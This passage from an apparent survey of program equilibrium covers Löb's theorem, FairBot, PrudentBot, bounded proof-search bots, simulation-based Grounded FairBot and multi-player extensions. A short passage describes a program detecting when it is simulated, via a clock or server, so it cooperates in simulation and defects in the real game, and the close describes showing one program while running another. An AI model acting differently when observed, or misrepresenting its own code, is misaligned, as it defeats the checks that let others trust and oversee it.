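In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft of 2012, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □A for the statement "there is a proof of A in Peano arithmetic". Since proofs have Gödel numbers too, □A is itself a statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem says:

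If Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, then it proves A.

In words, if Peano arithmetic can prove that A is true if it is provable, then it can prove A. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes □A → A for every A, so it's surprising that the system can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway. Let A be 0 = 1. Then □A → A means that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if the system could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

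The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself. As with quines, there is a sentence L that says "if this sentence has a proof, then A". Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □A → A. Then:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking that proof gives a further proof, of the statement that L has a proof. L says that A follows from this, so there is a proof of A.
2. By assumption, A is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, A is true.
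3. This is exactly what L says, so steps 1 and 2 prove L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, A is true.

All four steps work inside Peano arithmetic, so together they prove A there. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares such statements to self-fulfilling prophecies and mentions a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that depends on the patient's belief in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work.

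### Two FairBots with different code

Suppose two authors write FairBot independently. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues prove both statements in five lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. A and B.

Line 1 comes from the programs' code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates with it, which is □A → B, and the other half is the same with the programs swapped. Line 2 combines the two halves. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. Line 4 follows from lines 3 and 2 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as the statement, so line 5 follows.

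Only line 1 mentions the programs, and it's true of any two FairBots. They can use different programming languages or different schemes for numbering programs. They can even use different axioms, as long as both can prove everything that some suitable common system proves. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent can cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

### PrudentBot

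FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves that opponent_code returns C against my_code
       and PA+1 proves that opponent_code returns D against DefectBot:
        return C
    else: return D
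```

PA is Peano arithmetic, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA contains no contradiction. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the added test and PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the test only because PrudentBot uses the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA+1 includes PA's consistency as an axiom, so the proof takes only a few lines.

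The same applies when PrudentBot meets its copy. If it used PA for both tests, it couldn't prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other. With PA+1 for the DefectBot test, it can prove this, and each program then cooperates if it can prove that the other does, as with two FairBots. So PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot. It is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent does.

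The table shows what the program on the left earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent whose formula depends only on the opponent's move against that agent can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does. The agent's formula therefore has the same input in both cases, so the agent makes the same move.

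### Working out the moves without finding a proof

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents, so their moves against each other depend only on the logical formulas that define them. Barasz and colleagues calculate these moves with Kripke semantics, a standard tool for the logic of provability. For these programs, the method works in stages numbered from 0. At each stage, a statement counts as provable in PA if it was true at every earlier stage, so everything counts as provable at stage 0. A statement counts as provable in PA+1 if it was true at every earlier stage except stage 0. The moves eventually stop changing, and those are the moves the programs actually make.

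| Program and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with PA for both tests, against its copy | C | D | D | D |

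PrudentBot first defects against CooperateBot at stage 2. The test in PA+1 leaves out stage 0, so at stage 1 there is nothing to check and the test passes. At stage 2 the test covers stage 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the test fails.

Two of the paper's authors wrote a Haskell program that does such calculations. According to Critch and colleagues, it is fast enough to run tournaments among dozens of modal agents.

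The stages also show why no modal agent is best against all others. WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot up to some stage K, then behaves like FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has already settled on D by then if K is large enough, so WaitFairBot defects too and both get 1. CooperateBot gets 2 against WaitFairBot.

### The dispute over CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with an example about the common cold. Someone deciding whether to go out with a cold would rather stay home than infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in the hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus corresponds to CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating,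 and nobody feels obliged to do that.

The opposing view is that it is a virtue to cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues grant in a footnote that someone might call FairBot's generosity "no great fault". Barasz and colleagues reply that this view treats programs too much like people. They argue that many things can count as a CooperateBot in a suitably described game, and that people pursue their own goals without worrying about most of them. They make an exception for a virus clever enough to predict its host and mutate accordingly, because it might make sense to negotiate with it.

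They also point out that the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma for someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends. This settles the question inside the game, since a player who prefers 3 to 2 after taking everything into account should take the 3. But it also limits what the example can show, because nobody minds harming a virus, whereas a CooperateBot in a program game has an owner, who gets 0 instead of 2. We can't determine by logic whether the payoffs already reflect any concern for that owner, because that depends on the players.

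Critch and colleagues give a different reason to prefer PrudentBot. In a population, it could drive CooperateBots out of existence, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. They add that any such comparison should account for the extra proof search.

### JustBot and the opponent that reads the text

FairBot looks for a proof about its own code, and a small change to this condition produces an exploitable program. JustBot cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. It stores FairBot's text as data and doesn't use its own.

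FairBot applies the same condition, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. Modal agents can't distinguish between behaviorally equivalent programs, so none of them can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot, and therefore with JustBot.

An opponent that compares texts can exploit it easily:

```
Exploiter(opponent_code):
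    if opponent_code == FAIRBOT_TEXT: return C
    else: return D
```

This program provably cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot and JustBot both cooperate with it. FairBot gets 2, but JustBot gets 0 because its text differs from FairBot's.

A builder could accidentally create a JustBot by editing a FairBot quine's code but not its stored text, the same mistake that produced Z among the CliqueBots. The edited program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with the original, so an opponent that cooperates only with exact copies of the original can exploit it.

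### Limiting the search

A practical version of FairBot has to give up at some point. Critch and colleagues call theirs DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot:

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent_code):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves that opponent_code returns C against my_code:
            return C
    return D
```

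There are finitely many texts of at most k characters, so DupocBot(k) always halts. It is unexploitable for every k, for the same reason as FairBot. Whether it cooperates depends on k. With k = 10 it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof fits into ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that in any reasonable proof system, a proof that CooperateBot cooperates needs at most a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

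The harder question is what DupocBot(k) does against its copy. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, answers it with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. (The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published this work in 2019 under another title.) Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. In simplified form, the theorem says:

If the system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

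Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing down k, which takes roughly as many characters as k has digits. The resulting proof grows far more slowly than k, so for large k it fits within the limit, and both copies find it and cooperate.

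Few people expect the programs to cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument. Critch and colleagues later asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect. Most imagined an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which the self-referring sentence in Löb's argument avoids.

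Critch proves that two programs cooperate if both their limits on proof length are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. The programs can have different code and different limits. They must also allow themselves longer proofs against opponents with longer code, since a proof about a long program takes more space to write.

But if the opponent's code is so complicated that no proof of its cooperation fits within the limit, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Programmers who want their programs to cooperate with DupocBot therefore have a reason to write code that is easy to analyze.

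### CupodBot and other surprises

Critch and colleagues also define the reverse program, CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only when it has proof that the opponent does too. It so seems friendlier than DupocBot, and many readers expect it to cooperate more easily.

For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument is the same as the one showing that two DupocBots cooperate, with D in place of C. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. With a very small k, two CupodBots cooperate, because no proof of defection fits within the limit.

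Critch and colleagues suggest that before institutions reveal their inner workings to each other, they adopt policies like DupocBot's, under which each cooperates once it knows that the other will. Two organizations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then reveal their inner workings without such policies, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling.

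The results also extend to a randomized version, in which a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If k is large and q is at least 1/2, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

Another program in the paper, DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, then the opponent defects". For large k, it defects against every program, even CooperateBot, which never defects. Critch and colleagues state that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong. If DIMCID found a proof of its "if" statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true whatever the opponent does, and by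 the bounded theorem there is such a proof.

### Exchanging the two moves

Critch and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that for large k, DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates when the two meet. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests they would make opposite moves, but the proof system might not treat C and D alike. If C stands for the number 0 and D for 1, for instance, a proof about C could be shorter than the corresponding proof about D, and only the shorter one might fit within the limit.

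Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with a proof system that is symmetric between the moves. It extends Peano arithmetic with two symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

The programs search for these statements:

- DupocBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodBot(k) returns C against it.
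- CupodBot(k) looks for a proof that DupocBot(k) returns D against it.

Exchanging C and D everywhere, including in the programs' code, turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. It also turns DupocBot's statement into CupodBot's. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Either both statements have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does, so the searches succeed or fail together.
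2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would return C and CupodBot would return D. But DupocBot would then have a proof that CupodBot returns C, which is impossible in a sound system.
3. So both searches fail. DupocBot returns D, its default, and CupodBot returns C.

With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. Unlike the results that rely on Löb's theorem, this one holds for every k. It applies to the system that Duclaux and colleagues define, because the argument depends on that system's symmetry. In that system, any program and its mirror image make opposite moves against each other.

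### Machine-checked proofs

Duclaux and colleagues formalized all these results in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents built on large language models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks the proofs, but they do have to trust an existing library of logic and ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean.

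About 96,000 of the lines are used to prove one fact that the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs: if a statement has a proof, the system can also prove that such a proof exists, and this second proof is not too long. Critch and colleagues assume that the second proof's length is at most proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. DupocBot's cooperation with its copy therefore no longer depends on an assumption about the proof system.

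The closest earlier work is a Lean library by A. M. Berns, also from 2026. It covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof searches have no limit, so the library doesn't deal with proof length.

### Match-ups that nobody can decide yet

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairs if each program also plays its copy, and determine the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine pairs depend on an unsolved problem in logic. One of these nine pairs includes CupodTrollBot(k), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates.

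CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot, because DupocBot isn't CupodBot and the search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of this. It would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing.

Such a proof isn't always available. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so AntiBot defects. Any proof that it defects, including one that shows the search fails, must be longer than k symbols.

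The extra length such proofs need is related to the length of consistency proofs. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the proof of Con(n) must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols is possible. If DupocBot could find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, the system would also have a proof of Con(n) of about the same length, for n close to k. CupodTrollBot cooperates either way, so DupocBot gets 2 if it finds a proof and 3 if it doesn't.

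The same problem affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that uses the limit k for both searches. To cooperate with DupocBot(k) or with its own copy, it has to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot used PA+1 for this, but a limited program can only search through longer proofs. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the limit, two copies of the limited PrudentBot defect against each other and get 1 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each.

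This changes the practical side of the dispute over CooperateBot, because the test that gains PrudentBot one more unit against CooperateBot may lose it a unit against its own copies and against DupocBot. Until someone solves the problem about consistency proofs, a builder who expects to meet mostly these kinds of programs has a better guarantee with DupocBot.

### Finite searches that take too long

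DupocBot always halts, but not in any reasonable time. It searches through every possible text, and Python's 100 printable characters can form about 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need more than 10²⁰ years, and a useful proof would be much longer than 20 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore determine the outcomes by proving theorems about what the proof-searching programs would do, instead of running them.

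Checking a proof is fast, so most of the time goes into finding it. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't matter for their theorems. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on the two programs' code, so someone would have to prepare it for that pair. This brings back some of the advance coordination that FairBot was supposed to make unnecessary.

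A more flexible program could use the search methods of existing proof software to try promising lines of proof first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much the two programs could differ before the method fails.

It also isn't known how large k has to be. The bounded theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, then tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. According to Levine, an explicit formula would show what resources the programs need to cooperate, not only that cooperation is possible.

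## Cooperating after simulating the opponent

Searching for a proof takes far too long on a real computer, but computers run other programs all the time. So a program can try to find out what its opponent does by running it. CopyBot runs the opponent with CopyBot's own code as the input, then makes the same move:

```
CopyBot(opponent_code):
    return opponent_code(my_code)
```

This works against any opponent that reaches a move without simulating anyone. It also works if the players submit their programs one after the other. As Oesterheld points out in the AXRP interview, a player who sees CopyBot before choosing a program has a reason to choose one that cooperates with it.

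But two CopyBots never move, because each simulates the other without end.

### Limiting the simulation

Howard suggests simulating only the first N steps of the opponent's program. If the simulated opponent has moved by then, the program copies that move, a rule the paper calls TAT-FOR-TAT. Otherwise the program returns D. The fast program described earlier follows the same rule.

A program with a step limit of N always halts, but it defects against its own copy. If it finished within N steps against the copy, it would have to simulate the copy's entire run and then take at least one more step to return the result. It would therefore take longer than its copy, which is impossible because the two are identical. Both programs therefore run out of steps and return D.

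Raising the step limit N doesn't produce cooperation. A program with a much larger limit can simulate one with a smaller limit to the end, but it finds that the smaller-limit program runs out of steps and defects. For every N, there is a program that can predict more opponents, but all these programs defect against each other.

If the program returned C when it ran out of steps, two copies would cooperate. But an opponent could then waste N steps, return D and get 3.

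Limiting the depth of simulation with a counter also fails. Suppose each program receives a number, starting at 5 in the actual game, passes on one less to any program it simulates, and cooperates when the number reaches 0. Two copies cooperate. But someone can submit a program that returns D at 5 and C at any lower number. The other player simulates that program at 4, sees C, and cooperates, getting a payoff of 0. Cooperation fails for a similar reason in a repeated game with a known last round, where players can save their defection for the end.

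### Ending the chain at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem by letting chance end the chain. The program is called Grounded FairBot, and e is a small probability that its author chooses:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    with probability e: return C
    otherwise: return opponent_code(my_code)
```

Suppose players A and B both submit it with e = 0.1. One possible run of A's program looks like this:

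| Call | Program | Random draw | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's program, in the game | simulate | runs B's program |
| 2 | B's program, simulated | simulate | runs A's program |
| 3 | A's program, simulated | cooperate | returns C |

Call 2 copies the C from call 3, and call 1 copies it from call 2, so A's program cooperates. B's program makes its own random draws, so its chain may be longer or shorter. The length doesn't affect the result, because a chain can end only when some program returns C, and every other program in the chain copies that move. Two Grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, even though each simulates a run that differs from the other's actual run.

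The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − e it leads to another, which starts the same process again. The average number of calls, m, therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − e)m, which gives m = 1/e. With e = 0.1, the average is ten calls, counting the program itself and nine simulations. The chance of more than 50 calls is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero.

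Unlike the program with a level counter, Grounded FairBot gives the simulated opponent the same input it receives in the game. The opponent has no level number to check, so it can't cooperate in simulations and defect in the actual game.

In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that most of this computation is wasted, since nothing changes until a draw ends the chain. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could detect the pattern and draw the length of the chain directly. For two Grounded FairBots, it could skip that draw too, because every chain ends in C.

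### How large e can be

A larger e makes the program faster but gives more away to defectors. Against DefectBot, Grounded FairBot cooperates with probability e and otherwise simulates it and defects. DefectBot therefore earns 3e + (1 − e), or 1 + 2e, on average:

| e | Average calls against a copy | Grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
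| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

A copy of Grounded FairBot would earn 2 against the original, and an opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q. If e is at most 1/2, the second payoff is never more than 2, so a copy would gain nothing by switching to another program, including DefectBot (q = 0). Two copies with e up to 1/2 are therefore a program equilibrium. At e = 1/2, a defector earns as much as a cooperator, so a builder would choose a smaller e.

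Strictly speaking, Grounded FairBot fails the third check, because it sometimes cooperates with a program that defects against it. But its average payoff never falls below 1 − e, so a builder can reduce the loss by lowering e as far as the running time allows.

With other payoffs, a program that always defects earns eT + (1 − e)P, which is at most R if

e ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this gives 2/3, the limit in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

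If T is very large, a player may do better by defecting only occasionally. Each defection gains the player T − R. Grounded FairBot then defects occasionally too, but because its simulation uses separate random draws, it usually does so when the player is cooperating, which lowers the player's payoff by R − S. Rare defections bring no net gain only if T − R is at most (1 − e)(R − S). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this again means e can be at most 1/2. If T were 10 instead of 3, no e would be small enough. A player who submitted a coin flip would then average about 3.25 for small e, because all four combinations of moves would be almost equally likely.

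### CooperateBot and cheaper tests

Grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so it fails the fifth check. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives a reason not to exploit CooperateBot that applies even to a player who cares only about payoffs. Suppose the other player chooses at random from a series of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level cooperates with opponents that cooperate with the level below it.

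A program that meets level 0 can't distinguish the actual game from a simulation run by level 1. If it defects, level 1 defects against it. When the other player chooses level 0 with probability e, DefectBot earns 3e + (1 − e), as it does against Grounded FairBot.

This matters only if the opponent's programmer might have thought of such a scheme. Oesterheld expects most CooperateBots in a real tournament to come from people who misunderstood the game, and would try to exploit them there. A programmer can do this by adding a line that makes Grounded FairBot defect against any program that ignores its opponent's code, although Oesterheld calls such additions tricks.

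Level 1 takes less computation than Grounded FairBot because it needs only one short simulation, but the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that an opponent can exploit it when it is used on its own. Someone can submit a program that cooperates with opponents that ignore its code and defects against everyone else. This program cooperates with CooperateBot, so level 1 cooperates with it, but the program defects and level 1 gets 0. Any test that uses a stand-in opponent has this weakness, because a program that reads code can tell the stand-in from the real opponent.

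The post's next program edits the opponent's code. It replaces every simulation of itself in that code with the answer C, and cooperates if the edited opponent can no longer return D. This removes the nested simulations, but two copies of the program defect against each other. Each copy inspects code instead of simulating its opponent, so there is nothing to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the other copy will do.

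### Other games and more players

Oesterheld compares Grounded FairBot to Tit for Tat. Its random cooperation corresponds to Tit for Tat's opening move, and its simulation of the opponent replaces the previous round. The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round. Each program makes the strategy's opening move with probability e. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. According to the AXRP interview, an opponent can exploit the program exactly as much as it could exploit the original strategy.

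The method covers only strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. It can't reproduce a strategy that also depends on the player's own last move, or one that defects forever after a single defection. A program that reproduced either would have to run more than one simulation per call.

Games with three players have the same problem. If each program moves at once with probability e and otherwise simulates both of the others, each call leads to 2(1 − e) further calls on average. With e = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level of simulation contains about 357 calls on average. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra of simulations". Let h be the chance that the process ever ends. It ends if the first program moves at once or if both of its simulations end, so h = e + (1 − e)h². When e is below 1/2, the solution is h = e/(1 − e), which is 1/9 for e = 0.1.

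Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one of its opponents. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability e, and otherwise simulates one of the others at random and copies its move. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if e is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes all the other players.

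This doesn't work in the earlier game, where player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from player 2 or player 3 and giving it to the other. If player 2 defects in a simulation run by player 1's program, player 2 may only be responding to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation, so the program can't determine which of them to punish.

### Sharing the random numbers

Cooper and colleagues keep the simulations from multiplying endlessly by making them all stop at the same point. In their first version, every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first number below e. Suppose e = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The count is 2, and each program does the following:

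1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list without the first two numbers. That list begins with 0.04, so the count is 0, and the simulated programs make their opening moves at once.
2. It runs them all again on the list without the first number. The count is now 1, so the simulated programs work out the opening moves and respond to them.
3. It looks at both rounds of simulated moves and chooses its own move.

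The programs play an imaginary repeated game in which each round is the last with probability e, and only the last round counts. A simulated program can't tell how many numbers are missing from its list, so it can't cooperate in simulations and defect only in the actual game.

Many of these simulations are identical. If the programs repeat them, the average running time is infinite for small e, even though the programs halt with probability 1. If they store the results, the average is finite and grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/e.

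With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Their programs can sustain any payoffs the players could get with a shared lottery, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. The programs may also have private random numbers, which could make a player's actual move differ from the simulated one, so the equilibria include a punishment for any player whose program reads its private numbers.

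The players still have to agree on the list and on e in advance, because the theorem requires everyone to use the same ones. If the values of e differ, the programs still halt, but according to the AXRP interview they no longer correspond to an ordinary repeated game.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a related arrangement in which the players watch one simulation together. It simulates the situation they are in, which includes further simulations. Each simulation has a small chance of failing, so the series ends.

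### What goes wrong without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, the players may fail to coordinate on punishing a defector. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

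Two pirates can always limit the third's payoff to 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and gets 10. Suppose the pirates submit simulating programs, and pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two pirates' programs simulate it separately, so each detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

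If each of them hires a lawyer after detecting a defection, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they defect instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, because the game pays the first two defectors in numerical order. Either way, pirate 1 gains by switching.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no other way of simulating solves the pirates' problem. Their proof covers every program that uses the others' code only by running it and doesn't punish by refusing to halt. Exactly which equilibria such programs can reach is still unknown.

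The limits are less strict in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is an example, because cooperating always costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2. In these games, private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs that are above the minimax level and don't require a shared lottery. The game in which player 1 transfers 3 is also of this kind, and everyone can cooperate in it if e is below 1/6.

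Running more than one simulation can help even with two players. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it turns it into $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns the $4. Player 2 can then keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, player 2 can't gain by sometimes keeping everything. These simulations don't start further simulations, because player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4 without simulating player 1.

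### Do the different methods cooperate with each other?

The fourth check is whether a program cooperates with suitable programs written differently. The programs may differ in their whole approach, with one simulating its opponent and another looking for proofs. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld considers Grounded FairBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC comes from Critch and colleagues and cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then the opponent cooperates".

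Grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate, by a short argument:

1. If there is a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then Grounded FairBot cooperates too, either at once or by copying it.
3. So if there is a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
4. FairBot therefore cooperates, and so does Grounded FairBot.

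CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, is exactly the statement it has to prove.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, so it defects against Grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability e. Oesterheld therefore weakens this requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. The modified PrudentBot cooperates with Grounded FairBot if that threshold is at most 1 − e. With e = 0.1, for example, it cooperates if the threshold is 0.9 but defects if it is 0.95.

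The table shows average payoffs with e = 0.1:

| Opponent | Grounded FairBot earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot, FairBot or CIMCIC | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot with a threshold of 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot as first defined | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CliqueBot | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With suitable values of e and the threshold, every pair of the four programs cooperates and is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Two authors who each choose one of the four therefore don't have to agree on source code or even a method, although an author who chooses PrudentBot has to allow for other people's values of e.

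The note mostly ignores running time. Against DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limited proof search, Grounded FairBot has a 90% chance of having to run DupocBot's entire search, which no existing computer could finish. In a real tournament, the time limit would determine the outcome.

### Simulation compared with proof

Grounded FairBot is two lines long and requires no knowledge of how its opponent works. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Grounded FairBot only has to run the network and copy its move.

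To simulate its opponent, a program needs enough time and a version of the opponent it can run, including any data and other software the opponent uses. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. Such a program can defect against Grounded FairBot because a chain of simulations took too long, even though both would have cooperated if the chain had finished. A larger e makes such long chains less likely.

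A simulation also has to match the actual game. If the opponent can read a clock or contact a server, it may be able to detect when it is being simulated, and return C in the simulation but D in the game. This trick wouldn't work against FairBot, because a proof that the opponent cooperates would have to cover every time the clock might show and every reply the server might send. Grounded FairBot relies only on the runs it makes, so it is safe only if the organizer blocks all outside inputs to the programs.

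## Deciding when the opponent's code is only partly visible

Every method so far assumes that a program receives its opponent's complete code and that the computer runs exactly that code. CliqueBot compares the code it receives with its own, FairBot looks for proofs about it, and Grounded FairBot runs it, but none of them can check that the opponent will use it. An unexploitable program is therefore safe only if the code it reads is the code its opponent runs.

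Outside a tournament, players often know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention AI models that outsiders can query but not inspect, and agents that know only that they come from the same company.

### Showing one program and running another

Suppose each player submits two programs, one to show the opponent and one to run. An impostor can then run DefectBot while showing a different program. It can show a copy of K to the CliqueBot K, or show CooperateBot to FairBot and Grounded FairBot.

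No player cooperates in equilibrium under these rules. If the program a player runs cooperates, the player can replace it with DefectBot and keep showing the same code. The opponent's program receives the same text, so it makes the same move, and the player gains 1.

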